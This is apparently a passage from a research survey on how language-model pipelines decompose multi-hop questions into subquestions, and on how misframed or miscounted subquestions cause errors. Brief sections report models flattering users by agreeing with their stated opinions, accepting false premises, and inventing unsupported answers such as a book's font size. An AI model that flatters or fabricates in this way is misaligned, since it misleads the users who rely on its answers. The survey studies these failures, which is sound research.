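A subquestion may contain a pronoun or shortened name that is clear only alongside the original question. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gives the example "Who is their current manufacturer of their uniform kits?", which doesn't identify the team. A model was meant to translate such questions into formal database queries. The researchers inspected five cases in which it produced no query, and all five questions lacked necessary context. A usable version of the example would name the team, as in "Who manufactures Ajax's uniform kits?"

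That failure is easy to notice. A subquestion does more harm when it has lost context but still seems complete. Another question in the experiments of Madhwal and colleagues is about the area of the most populous city in Punjab. GPT-5.1 answered the subquestion "What is the most populous city in Punjab?" with Lahore and gave Lahore's area, 1,772 km². The reference answer is 310 km², apparently for Ludhiana, because Punjab is the name of both a Pakistani province and an Indian state. The original question was already ambiguous, so the decomposition could not have resolved it. But suppose the user had written "the Indian state of Punjab" and the decomposer had shortened this to "Punjab". A node with access to the user's question could search for the right Punjab. An isolated node would probably answer Lahore, which would be correct for the subquestion it received.

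The same subquestion can therefore be sound in self-ask, where the original question stays in the text, but misframed in a system with context isolation. Later steps also need the entity found at the previous step. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) notes that a subquestion without this entity can fail to retrieve the relevant passages. Its proposed system therefore writes the entity into each subquestion that needs it.

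### Too many steps and too few

The effect of a miscounted step is easy to see in a family tree. In *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026), three agents, each a separate run of reasoning, look for the paternal grandfather of Arthur Gore, 2nd Earl of Arran. All three correctly find his father, the 1st Earl, and then the 1st Earl's father, Sir Arthur Gore, 2nd Baronet, who is the correct answer. Two of the agents continue through Paul Gore to another Sir Arthur Gore, the 1st Baronet, and answer with him, so a majority vote chooses the wrong man. The last subquestion should have been "Who was the father of the 1st Earl of Arran?" The superfluous one, "Who was the father of the 2nd Baronet?", also has a true answer.

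*MemReread* (2026) contains an example of the opposite mistake. Its system reads a long text in pieces, keeps notes, and writes subquestions to decide what to reread. Asked for the paternal grandmother of John, Duke of Durazzo, it settled on Maria of Hungary, who was his mother. To check, it asked, "What is the relationship between Maria of Hungary and Charles II of Naples?" The answer, that they were husband and wife, was true but did not test the claim. The useful subquestion was "Who was the mother of Charles II of Naples?" The notes already contained the answer, Beatrice of Provence, but the system never used it.

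In their annotations, Yadav and colleagues counted a step for each new document a model drew on and compared the total with the number the question required. Taking too many steps was the most consistent error across all three collections, and it worsened as questions required more steps. On questions that needed four steps, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model put irrelevant steps before or among the necessary ones 73% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 45% of the time. Both percentages would fit a set of only 11 questions (8 and 5 of them, respectively), so the gap between the two models may be largely chance.

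Wrong answers were more common when irrelevant steps came early in the reasoning than when they came at the end. This makes sense for a model that writes one continuous text, because by the end it already has the answer and can ignore any irrelevant steps that follow. Late irrelevant steps may do more harm in a pipeline. If the program returns the answer to the last subquestion as the final answer, as decomposed prompting does in its simplest form, an extra subquestion at the end replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

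Language models sometimes decompose questions that don't need it. Linders and Tomczak (2025), in *Knowledge Graph-extended Retrieval Augmented Generation for Question Answering*, built a system that answers questions about films from a knowledge graph. A compressed version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote the subquestions and was prompted to decide first whether a question needed any. In a sample of 100 single-fact questions, it wrote extra subquestions about 16% of the time, mostly when the question was vague, such as a request to describe a film. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 24%, and a stronger model would probably do better. The extra subquestions made answers longer and sometimes overcomplicated. The full system also scored slightly lower on single-fact questions than a version without decomposition.

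The same decomposer occasionally wrote too few subquestions for longer chains. A typical long question in that collection is "Who are the directors of the films written by the writer of Blue Collar?" A full decomposition has separate subquestions for who wrote Blue Collar, which films that person wrote, and who directed those films. An incomplete one combines the last two into "Who directed the films that person wrote?" This decomposition is still valid, but its second subquestion requires two hops at once, which is the difficulty that splitting was supposed to remove.

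An experiment with images gives a better idea of the harm done by needless splitting. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a model to ask itself subquestions before answering a question about an image. Out of 500 test questions, the trained model correctly answered 69 that the original model had got wrong, but missed 42 that the original had got right. These losses were concentrated in simple questions, such as those about colour. Given "What sport is being played?", the model might ask "What activity are the people doing?", which only restates the question. In many of the losses, the model found the right concept when answering a subquestion but reworded it in the final answer, which then no longer matched the reference answer.

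### How a filled-in reference hides an error

The mistakes so far begin with the decomposer. A subquestion can also go wrong when the decomposer has planned correctly and an earlier node has not. Take a plan for the Lost Gravity question:

1. Which company manufactured Lost Gravity?
2. The company #1 is from which country?

Suppose the first node answers "Vekoma", a Dutch maker of roller coasters, when the right answer is Mack Rides. The program replaces #1 with that answer and sends the next node "The company Vekoma is from which country?" This subquestion correctly presupposes that Vekoma is a company and that it comes from some country. The node searches, finds reliable pages about Vekoma and gives a true answer, "the Netherlands". The right subquestion would have been "The company Mack Rides is from which country?", but no one could tell that from the wording of the two subquestions alone.

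Suppose the first node is asked which company manufactured Lost Gravity. The next subquestion asks only which country the named company comes from, and this has a correct answer for every real company, whether or not it manufactured Lost Gravity. However carefully the second node works, it will find no evidence that the first answer is wrong, because its subquestion includes the company's name but not the reason for choosing it. This is true whether a program inserts the name into a template or the decomposer writes it, as in the demonstration by Khot and colleagues.

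The error stays hidden when the wrong answer is of the expected type. "Polk County" in place of a city at least clashed with the word "city" in the template, but a node that should return a company or a person will nearly always return one. Madhwal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro when the artist who did the cover art of The Savage Frontier was born. Working through a list of subquestions, the model named Keith Parkinson as the artist and gave his birth date, 22 October 1958. "When was Keith Parkinson born?" is a well-formed question and the model answered it correctly, but the artist was Larry Elmore, who was born on 5 August 1948.

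The error would be possible to detect if the template kept the description along with the name, as in "#1, the maker of Lost Gravity, is from which country?" With the wrong answer filled in, this becomes "Vekoma, the maker of Lost Gravity, is from which country?" The subquestion now presupposes D(Vekoma), which is false, and a node with a search tool could discover this by looking up the coaster. The longer wording in effect turns a misframed subquestion into a false-premise subquestion. When the earlier answer is right, the added premise is true and the correct answer to the subquestion stays the same.

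This is an inference from how the pipeline works, not a measured result. Neither Khot and colleagues nor Madhwal and colleagues compared the two wordings, and the templates used by Madhwal and colleagues insert only the bare answer. Other design rules discourage the longer version. A non-redundancy rule would count the description as an overlap with the first subquestion, and the prompt in *MultiCube-RAG*, which bans attributive clauses, would probably exclude it too. Those rules make subquestions easier to search for, but they remove the only words that connect a name to the original question.

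Keeping the description might also help less than expected, because the node has to check the premise and needs something to check it against. In the Savage Frontier case, the model had no search tool. It answered all the subquestions in a single call, so its context included the words about the cover art, but it still gave Parkinson's birth date. When asked the whole question directly, the same model gave Elmore's date.

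A node that does search may repeat the first node's mistake. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, traced failures at individual steps on three standard collections. In nearly half of these failures, the system had retrieved the right passage but failed to extract the fact it needed. A second node that reads the same passage could miss the same fact, though its task is easier because it only has to compare a name with the text. It could also object to a correct name, as Gemini did to many true premises in Wang and colleagues' tests.

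Madhwal and colleagues' main experiment offers indirect evidence that answering subquestions in isolation lowers accuracy. They gave nine models the same hand-checked subquestions in two ways. In one, a single call received the whole list. In the other, each call received one subquestion, with the earlier answers filled in and the original question left out. For the three strongest models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash), the isolated version scored lower in 17 of 18 comparisons across six collections. Most of the gaps were small, but on MuSiQue GPT-5.1 scored 46.1% in isolation and 54.3% in one call. Since the plans were correct, the loss must come from carrying them out. One plausible reason is that an isolated call lacks the context needed to detect a wrong name filled in from an earlier answer. However, the single call also had worked examples in its prompt, and some of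 the smaller models did better in isolation, so the experiment does not establish the cause.

### Counts from recent error studies

Error studies from 2026 separate some of these causes, although they label whole attempts at a question rather than individual subquestions. In the largest, Liang and colleagues collected 1,243 failed attempts by eight open-weight models on five sets of hard search questions. A language model suggested where each attempt went wrong, and one of four annotators then chose the earliest decisive error and assigned it a single cause.

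| Cause | Failed runs | Share | Median position in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandled the candidate answers it had found | 338 | 27% | 50% |
| Never searched for the key evidence | 284 | 23% | 40% |
| Accepted an answer that breaks a stated condition | 238 | 19% | 84% |
| Relied on a source without verifying it | 205 | 16% | 59% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong entity or relation | 141 | 11% | 62% |
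| Gave an answer without support | 37 | 3% | 100% |

The 238 runs that broke a stated condition are the closest match to dropped constraints, but only a loose one. This category requires that the agent had information showing the conflict. If an agent left a condition out of its searches and so never found the relevant evidence, the annotators would normally have counted the run under missing evidence. The positions in the table also suggest a loose match. Agents typically accepted a condition-breaking answer 84% of the way through a run, when they were choosing a final answer, but typically failed to search for key evidence at 40%. A subquestion that omits a date is more likely to be among the search failures.

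The 141 runs with misattached facts include reversed relations, confusion between people with the same name, and facts carried over from one candidate to another. This group therefore contains both misread relations and wrong entities of the kind that a reference would pass on to a later subquestion. Across all causes, the agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after the decisive error, which is consistent with later searches seldom exposing an earlier mistake.

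*KGVoyager* (2026) reports on a different kind of system, an agent that explores a knowledge graph and writes a formal query. A language model classified 156 cases in which the agent had scored zero in all three attempts. In 29 of them (19%), the agent had linked part of the question to the wrong item in the graph. Nine of these involved a wrong entity, such as a different author's identifier, and a query with this mistake is as well formed as the right one. In another 20 cases (13%), the agent had the right terms but got the constraints, the direction of a relation or the path between facts wrong. The most common problem, in 56 cases (36%), was that the agent produced no usable query or one that failed to run, which a system can detect without understanding the question.

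## How often decomposers go wrong, and what it costs

To find out how often a decomposer writes an invalid list of subquestions, researchers have to examine the decompositions themselves, because studies that start from failed answers leave out the questions that were answered correctly. In the clearest count, Madhwal and colleagues judged 17 of 120 decompositions written by a large open model to be invalid, about one in seven. The effect of these mistakes on final answers is harder to measure, because a stronger decomposer often does other parts of the task better too, and some answers are wrong even when every subquestion is right.

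### Reading the decompositions

The most direct way to measure how often decomposers go wrong is to have people read each decomposition and judge whether it fits the original question. Madhwal and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, on 20 questions from each of six collections. They accepted a decomposition if it was consistent with the question and kept the intended chain of steps, and 103 of the 120 (85.8%) passed. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be from 78% to 91%.

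The flaw rate is lower for single subquestions than for whole lists, since one bad subquestion can spoil a list. If every list had three subquestions and flaws occurred independently, flaws in 5% of subquestions would spoil 14% of lists.

Some of the 103 valid decompositions may contain false-premise subquestions, because the criterion concerns the structure of the decomposition. A reader could accept "When did the director of Jaws die?" as a sensible step without checking whether he is dead. The questions were also cleaner than those of real users, because the researchers had already removed the ambiguous and logically flawed ones. The researchers didn't sort the 17 failures by type, so the audit gives no separate rates for misframed subquestions and missing steps.

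The result applies to one model from 2024 that wrote all its subquestions in advance. Newer models probably do better, and Madhwal and colleagues warn that weaker ones are less dependable.

### Matching steps against a gold decomposition

Audits are slow, so researchers also use a program to compare a model's list with a gold decomposition. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash received both lists and counted how many gold steps the model's list covered. If the gold list has g steps, the model's list has n, and m steps match, then

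precision = m / n and recall = m / g.

About 16% of Qwen2.5-72B's steps had no counterpart in the gold list (precision 0.841), and it missed about 13% of the gold steps (recall 0.869). Its lists were on average 8% longer than the gold ones.

Many questions have more than one valid decomposition, so an unmatched step isn't necessarily a mistake. Madhwal and colleagues therefore consider the manual audit the better guide to practical use. A flawed step might also count as a match, because their instructions to Gemini allowed for "minor scope differences". Gemini might, for example, accept a subquestion about the highest slugging percentage that had lost the words "in 1954".

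Chen, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Searcher*, use step matching to train a decomposer. Their program converts each subquestion into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then pairs the model's subquestions with the gold ones and keeps the pairs whose similarity exceeds 0.8. The decomposer's reward is

2m / (n + g).

One of their example questions is who the maternal grandfather of Antiochus X Eusebes was. Two subquestions are enough: who his mother was, and who her father was. An untrained Qwen model wrote both and added a third about how the man it had found was related to Antiochus. If the first two match the gold list, the reward is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8. A list with only the first subquestion would get 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67. The scores are fairly close, although only the longer list contains everything needed for the answer. A list with "father" in place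 of "mother" might also score well, since changing one word may leave the vectors similar enough to match.

Comparing only the number of steps is even cruder. *From Query to Logic* (2025) reports the average F1 scores of a system's answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA by the length of its lists of steps. F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Lists of the reference length made up 46.4% of the total, and their answers averaged 0.479. Answers averaged 0.408 when the list was one step too short and 0.686 when it was one step too long.

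The researchers concluded that a redundant step does little harm and often helps. But the type of question may explain part of the difference. They set the reference length to the number of facts a question requires. A comparison question requires two facts, but a natural list for it has a third subquestion that compares them. If the system answered comparison questions more accurately than other types, lists one step longer than the reference would score well even though no step was redundant.

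### Decomposers on unfamiliar questions

A decomposer can do well on one collection of questions and badly on another. Han and Gardent (2025), in *Generating Complex Question Decompositions in the Face of Distribution Shifts*, trained versions of Flan-T5-large, a small Google model, on gold decompositions from three collections and tested each version on all three. Their measures included the share of decompositions worded exactly like the gold ones and graph edit distance, which is how much the model's arrangement of steps must change to match the gold arrangement. A lower distance is better.

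| Test collection | Identical wording, trained on the same collection | Identical wording, trained on another | Edit distance, same collection | Edit distance, another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 87.4% | 0% to 21.5% | 0.02 | 0.43 to 0.55 |
| MuSiQue | 16.2% | 0% to 1.1% | 0.23 | 0.46 to 0.55 |
| Break | 18.5% | 0% | 0.21 | 0.59 to 0.61 |

The fall in identical wording exaggerates the problem. Break's annotators had to write the gold decompositions in a restricted vocabulary, so a model trained on MuSiQue's ordinary English could split a Break question perfectly and still not match the wording. But the edit distances also rose sharply, which suggests that the models divided the questions differently. The 87.4% is high because 2WikiMultiHopQA's questions come from a small set of templates, which a trained model can learn.

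Zhou and colleagues reported a similar limit with prompts in 2022. Their decomposer split synthetic word lists perfectly, but they wrote in their paper's limitations section that decomposition prompts typically don't generalise well across domains, and that even within one domain a prompt may not work on harder problems.

Han and Gardent partly overcame the difficulty by training larger models on decompositions that four small language models had written and ranked. After training on the decompositions of Break questions, Llama 3.1 8B also split MuSiQue questions better than before. Qwen 2.5 7B, however, did not reliably improve on unfamiliar questions.

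### Changing only the decomposer

To measure how much a bad decomposition harms the final answer, researchers can swap one decomposer for another, keep everything else fixed, and compare the answers. Audits and step matching don't measure this harm. Han and Gardent swapped decomposers for two small answering models, which received the passages containing the facts and worked through the subquestions.

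On MuSiQue, with Llama 3.1 8B answering the subquestions, replacing Gemma 2 9B with GPT-4o as the decomposer raised exact match by 9.6 points, from 36.8% to 46.4%. With Qwen 2.5 7B answering, the same change raised it by six points, from 41.4% to 47.4%. How much a weak decomposer lowers exact match therefore depends partly on the model that answers its subquestions.

The swap also shows that identical wording can be a misleading measure of a decomposition's quality. Only 0.7% of GPT-4o's decompositions for MuSiQue had the same wording as the gold ones. Flan-T5, trained on gold decompositions, matched them far more often, but its subquestions led to fewer correct answers (42.5% with Llama answering) than GPT-4o's did.

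Swapping one decomposer for another shows the difference between them, but not how many flawed subquestions either one wrote. The swap can also hide flaws, because an answering model may reach the right answer despite a bad subquestion.

Researchers can also remove the decomposer altogether, as Nahid and Rafiei (2025) did in *PRISM* with a system that selects passages for a question. Without the decomposer, the system selected 68.8% of the necessary passages on MuSiQue, down from 83.2%, but on HotpotQA the share fell only from 90.9% to 86.8%. MuSiQue has chains of up to four hops, so a system that works from the original question alone can overlook more intermediate facts.

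### The capacity sweeps of July 2026

In the largest recent swap experiment, Cai and colleagues varied the size of the models in their search agent one role at a time. First, they kept Qwen3-1.7B as the searcher and tried six models as the main agent, which writes the subquestions. Then they kept DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the main agent and tried the same six models as the searcher. Qwen3-32B always wrote the final answer. They scored the answers to 3,869 questions by exact match and averaged the scores over four runs.

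| Model in the varied role | Main agent varied, searcher fixed | Searcher varied, main agent fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.86 | 39.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.04 | 40.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.59 | 41.04 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.26 | 40.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.94 | 40.45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.18 | 41.77 |

Strengthening the main agent raised the score by 11.3 points, compared with 2.6 points for strengthening the searcher. Cai and colleagues conclude that decomposition is the bottleneck in such systems. They illustrate this with the Montgomerie case, in which the small main agent wrote a subquestion about the wrong parent.

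*Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that carry out long tasks. Its system has a planner, an actor that carries out the plan, and a memory manager. The paper estimates how fast performance rose when one component was enlarged and when all three were. The coefficient for this rate was 16.0 for the planner alone, about the same as for all three together (15.6), and 5.6 for the memory manager alone.

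### Is decomposition the bottleneck?

The sweeps show that the main agent matters more than the searcher in this system, but the subquestions may not account for the whole difference. The main agent's prompt also makes it responsible for judging whether the evidence is sufficient. It reads the searchers' reports, decides what is still missing, and chooses when to stop. A stronger model could write the same first subquestion as a weaker one and still do better by noticing that a report hadn't answered it.

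The results on PopQA, one of the five collections, suggest that these other jobs matter. PopQA questions are about single facts, so there is nothing to split. Yet with a stronger main agent, a language-model judge accepted 46.7% of answers, up from 39.9%. Some of this gain may still come from better subquestions, because the prompt forbids the main agent from passing on the original question, and a weak agent may distort a simple question when rewriting it.

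A stronger searcher slightly lowered the score on PopQA, which also affects the comparison between the two roles. On the other four collections together, the judged gains come to about 18 points from a stronger main agent and 5 from a stronger searcher. The main agent still has a much larger effect, but the ratio is lower than the four to one in the exact-match scores.

An agent can write a good subquestion and then stop pursuing it before finding an answer. Wei, Zhang and Ouyang (2026) call this "search drift" in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*. To prevent it, they gave the agent a register of open subquestions and the evidence found for each, without changing the search index or the language model. On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, the number of wrong answers with a necessary passage missing fell from 382 to 234.

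The register improved the final answers much less. The 382 cases were 69% of all wrong answers without the register, and the 234 were 44% with it, so the total fell only from about 550 to about 530. The agent had the necessary passages more often, but it also more often settled on an answer too early or declined to give one.

Another problem with the sweeps is that DeepSeek-V4-Flash may already know many of the answers. Even when Qwen3-32B writes the final answers, the main agent can use what it knows to choose its subquestions. An agent that already knows who someone's father was can more easily recognise a wrong report and ask again. The step from Qwen3-32B to DeepSeek accounts for 5.2 of the 11.3 points. The other 6.1 points came from models within the Qwen3 family, still well above the 1.3 points that the same models gained as searchers.

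The searcher sweep also used only the strongest main agent, whose clear subquestions may have made searching easy. Runs with the same model in both roles partly address this limitation. With Qwen3-14B as the main agent, replacing the 1.7B searcher with a 14B one raised exact match by 4.3 points, from 32.26 to 36.55. With Qwen3-32B in both roles, the gain was 2.9 points, and with Qwen3-4B, the score fell slightly. Cai and colleagues didn't test the weakest main agent with the strongest searcher.

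Training could improve the small searcher as much as increasing its size could. The untrained 1.7B model searched twice for the same subquestion in only 11 of 6,348 calls. After training on examples that included second searches, it scored 41.81, slightly above the DeepSeek searcher. This supports the paper's claim that a good search model can be small. It also means that a small searcher's score in the sweep partly reflects how rarely it searches again, which training can correct.

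Chen and colleagues' experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the subquestions, because their planner writes all of them before any search begins. Another copy of the model then searches, decides when it has enough evidence, and writes the final answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, training only the planner raised average exact match from 30.4 to 33.8, and training only the second copy raised it to 33.6. With Qwen2.5-3B, training only the planner raised it from 12.6 to 18.1, while training only the second copy raised it to 24.2.

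These results are consistent with the sweeps, since training a model is different from replacing it with a larger one. But they show that how much each role contributes depends on how the designer divides the work. In Chen and colleagues' system, the model that searches also judges the evidence, whereas in Cai and colleagues' system the main agent does much of the judging, so any improvement in judging counts towards "decomposition". A cleaner test would have a strong model write the subquestions and a weak one read the reports and decide when to stop.

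### Shares of errors

Some researchers estimate how many wrong answers are due to decomposition by sorting a system's errors by the component at fault. *PRoH* (2025) attributes 33% of its system's errors to planning, which includes decomposition, and 43% to writing the final answer. In a sample of 200 errors, *FAIR-RAG* (2025) attributes 36.5% to the system's control logic, which includes decomposition, filtering the evidence, refining the searches and judging whether the evidence is sufficient. It attributes another 32.5% to retrieval, and in the remaining 31.0% the system had correct evidence but still answered wrongly.

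These percentages are shares of a system's errors, while the audit's figure is a share of all decompositions. Suppose a system receives 100 questions, 14 of its decompositions are invalid, and each of these leads to a wrong answer. Decomposition then accounts for 28% of the system's errors if it gets 50 questions wrong in total, but 70% if it gets only 20 wrong. The share of errors due to decomposition can therefore rise just because other parts of the system have improved.

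The sorting is also unreliable. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted faults at known steps of a search, let the system continue, and tested whether several methods could find the faulty step. One method, which checks whether the system retrieved the expected evidence, found 91% of the faults planted at the first hop but none of those at the second or third. It attributed nearly every failure to the first hop. A language-model judge and a method that repairs one hop at a time located between 25% and 48% of the later faults. Planted retrieval faults differ from flawed subquestions, but a misframed subquestion is probably at least as hard to trace, since the evidence retrieved for it can be correct.

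### Accuracy with gold decompositions

In their main experiment, Madhwal and colleagues had models answer hand-checked subquestions from memory, so the results also show how much error remains when the decomposer makes no mistakes. As a baseline, they asked each model the original questions directly. The last two columns of the table give the average change from this baseline, in percentage points, across the six collections.

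| Model | MuSiQue, asked directly | MuSiQue, gold subquestions one at a time | Average change, gold list in one call | Average change, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2% | 16.4% | +10.7 | +14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.0% | 26.2% | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.5% | 31.2% | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.2% | 35.8% | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.5% | 45.5% | +0.6 | −3.1 |
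| GPT-5.1 | 53.9% | 46.1% | +0.3 | −3.7 |

Models of up to about 70 billion parameters gained a great deal from gold subquestions, though not on every collection. On Bamboogle, a set of two-hop questions, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy rose from 31.7% to 61.0%. The three frontier models gained little or nothing when given the subquestions as a list in one call, and usually lost accuracy when they answered them one at a time. GPT-5.1 lost the most from answering one at a time, dropping 7.8 points on MuSiQue, or about 22 of the 282 questions.

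Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have already learned to do this multi-step reasoning internally. If so, giving them subquestions helps little. This comparison covers only direct answering and gold subquestions, so it doesn't measure how much worse GPT-5.1 would do with flawed ones.

A model can answer a question wrongly even when the question is split correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to name the tallest building in the state where Yosemite National Park is located. Given gold subquestions about the state and then its tallest building, the model correctly answered California but then named Salesforce Tower instead of the reference answer, Wilshire Grand Center. When asked the original question directly, it gave the reference answer.

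Missing knowledge was a more common problem. Madhwal and colleagues examined cases in which a frontier model's direct answer differed from its answer with the gold list. They also use this disagreement as a signal to abstain. In about 67% of these cases, both answers were wrong. With the list, GPT-5.1's answer changed from wrong to right in 15.3% of the cases and from right to wrong in 17.6%.

Models can also fail to combine facts that they get right separately. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that in up to 18% of cases, a model answered the subquestions correctly but got the two-hop question wrong. The compositionality gap that Press and colleagues measured in 2022 therefore still exists in some settings.

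Zhou and colleagues tested least-to-most prompting on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, and the model solved 62.4% of them. It could solve almost all the rest when they wrote the decomposition by hand. An arithmetic problem includes the numbers needed to solve it, so the remaining steps are easy once the problem is split correctly. But a factual question may require something the model never learned, and then better subquestions won't help unless the model can search for the answer.

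Cai and colleagues' system is closer to the arithmetic case, because its searcher can look up facts in an index that the researchers had checked for missing documents. A bad subquestion is therefore more likely to be the cause when the system gets an answer wrong. Without search, other causes can account for most errors. GPT-5.1 got more than half of the MuSiQue questions wrong when it answered gold subquestions one at a time, and none of those errors came from the decomposition.

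## Why the answering model does not object

The answering model is the first that could object to a flawed subquestion from the decomposer. Asked which American company manufactured Lost Gravity, for example, it could reply that the manufacturer was German. Often it answers the subquestion instead. The model usually lacks the information it would need to object to a misframed subquestion. A false premise is stated in the subquestion itself, but some published prompts instruct the model to answer no matter what, and language models accept many false premises even without such instructions.

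### What an isolated node can detect

Under context isolation, a node's answer depends only on its instructions, the subquestion and any pages it retrieves. "In what country does Lost Gravity stand?" is a sound first step if the user wants the population of that country. It is misframed if the user wants to know where the manufacturer built the coaster. The node receives the same text either way. If q is the subquestion, and Q₁ and Q₂ are two original questions that lead to it, then

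P(objection | q, Q₁) = P(objection | q, Q₂).

A node that objected to q in 30% of the cases where q is misframed would therefore also object in 30% of the cases where q is sound. Over many subquestions, a node could do slightly better than guessing if some wordings are misframed more often than others, but for any one wording it cannot tell the misframed cases from the sound ones.

A false premise is in the wording of the subquestion, so isolation does not hide it. Isolation only removes clues from elsewhere, such as an earlier node's report that mentions where Mack Rides is based.

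If the node were given the original question, it could object to a misframed subquestion, but it might still be unlikely to. In self-ask, for example, a model that misread "paternal grandmother" when it wrote a follow-up question will probably still use the wrong relation when it answers.

### What isolation gains and costs

Radhakrishnan and colleagues isolated their nodes to make the model's written reasoning more faithful, meaning closer to how the model reaches its answer. A hint in the user's message can change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning, but it cannot influence a node that does not receive it.

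Their experiment used 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 each from HotpotQA (yes/no questions only), StrategyQA, OpenBookQA (elementary science), and TruthfulQA, whose questions people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The model had the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. In one test of bias, the user's message suggested a wrong answer, and in the other, the correct option in every demonstration was A. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

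| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one shared context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without bias | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Change when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Change when every demonstration's answer is A | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| Average change under bias | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

The protection comes from answering subquestions in separate contexts, not from splitting the question. When the model wrote and answered subquestions in one shared context, wrong suggested answers hurt its performance even more than they did with chain-of-thought prompting. Most of the advantage in the last row comes from the test with suggested answers. The three methods differ little on the other test, and the researchers suspect that the 2.1-point gain is noise.

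Factored decomposition was less accurate than chain-of-thought prompting on all four collections, by 3.4 points (TruthfulQA) to 5.3 points (OpenBookQA). The experiment doesn't show how much of this loss came from flawed subquestions that a node with more context would have flagged. Some of it probably did, since the researchers saw the decomposer write subquestions that made no sense on their own.

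Another of their tests shows that isolation removes information indiscriminately. Users described themselves and their opinions, then asked a question about philosophy, politics or language-processing research. A model that ignored the user's opinions should disagree with them about half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7% of its answers with factored decomposition and 4.7% with chain-of-thought prompting.

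The researchers did not count this drop in flattery as better reasoning. They thought the model flattered users less because the decomposer's subquestions had probably left out the information needed to work out the users' views. The same loss of information can remove a misleading hint from one subquestion, but it can also remove the words that would have shown that another was misframed.

### Prompts that demand an answer

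Even when a node could detect a flaw, its instructions may leave it no way to report one. The prompt that Madhwal and colleagues used for isolated subquestions includes the line "Always answer; if unsure, provide your best single answer." Under the same prompt, the node must give only the answer, in one to three words where possible. A node that followed these instructions would have to name a company when asked which American company manufactured Lost Gravity.

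The instruction was reasonable in their experiment because people had already checked every subquestion and the researchers needed answers they could score. But when a system reuses the prompt and has a model write the subquestions, there is no guarantee that anyone has checked them.

Their plans also declare a type for each answer, such as a piece of text, a list or a whole number. This keeps the answers in a form that the program can insert into later subquestions, but it also restricts what a node can return. If a subquestion is "In what year did the director of Jaws die?" and its answer must be a whole number, the answering model has no valid way to indicate that he is alive. A text field could hold the words "he is still alive", but a program that expects a year would insert those words into the next subquestion as if they were a year.

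The node prompt in factored decomposition is more permissive and lets the model answer "Unknown" if it doesn't know the answer and "can't make a reasonable guess or inference", or if it lacks the necessary context. One of the five demonstrations shows this with the question "What is the dog's name?", when no dog has been mentioned. The other four use ordinary questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and none of these contains a false premise.

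"Unknown" is also ambiguous. In reply to the question about the American company, it could mean that the node couldn't find the manufacturer, that it couldn't tell what Lost Gravity is, or that no American company built it. The decomposer would need to search again in the first case, add context in the second and remove the word "American" in the third, but it can't tell from "unknown" alone which case applies.

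Radhakrishnan and colleagues give an example in which a node should have used "Unknown" but did not. The original question, from TruthfulQA, was "When should you watch out for vampires?", and the correct option was that you shouldn't, because vampires aren't real. The decomposer's first subquestion was whether vampires exist according to folklore, and the node answered no. The subquestion was misframed, since the original question concerns the real world, but a node that received only the subquestion could not have detected this.

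Other nodes answered that folklore has vampires active at night and affected by the moon. The decomposer then combined all this into one last subquestion: given that vampires do not exist, are active at night and are affected by the moon, when should you watch out for them? The subquestion contradicts itself, and it includes the fact that makes it unanswerable, that vampires do not exist. The node answered "During a new moon", and the final call chose the option about dark places.

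The researchers also include a run on this question in which the subquestions shared one context. The model asked whether vampires are real and answered that they are fictional. It then asked about vampire mythology anyway and chose the option about watching out at night. It got the answer wrong even though its context contained both the original question and the decisive fact. These are only two sample outputs from a 2023 model, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often.

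Telling a model it can decline to answer may not be enough to make it do so. As a baseline for their own method, Madhwal and colleagues told models to reply "I don't know" when unsure and gave 15 demonstrations, four of which ended in that reply. The scores they report for GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue imply that it declined only about 16% of the questions it had otherwise answered wrongly. These questions were sound, so the test measured whether the model admits ignorance, not whether it rejects a premise.

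### How often models object unprompted

An answering model with neutral instructions can still accept a false premise. The studies that measure this use questions written by users or researchers, not subquestions written by a decomposer. MultiHoax puts false premises inside multi-hop questions, but it gives the model each question without splitting it into subquestions. How well these results apply to subquestions depends on how closely the tested questions resemble them.

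In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eleven models as recommendation assistants for films, news, local businesses, sports products and books. Each prompt contained a user's history, a list of items and a flawed request, but did not ask the model to look for flaws. In one example, the user wants a book with a font larger than 12 points, but the data doesn't include font sizes. A good assistant points this out instead of recommending a book and inventing its font size.

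Three language models judged whether each response had identified the flaw. Their combined verdict matched the human annotators' verdict on 95.2% of 500 responses.

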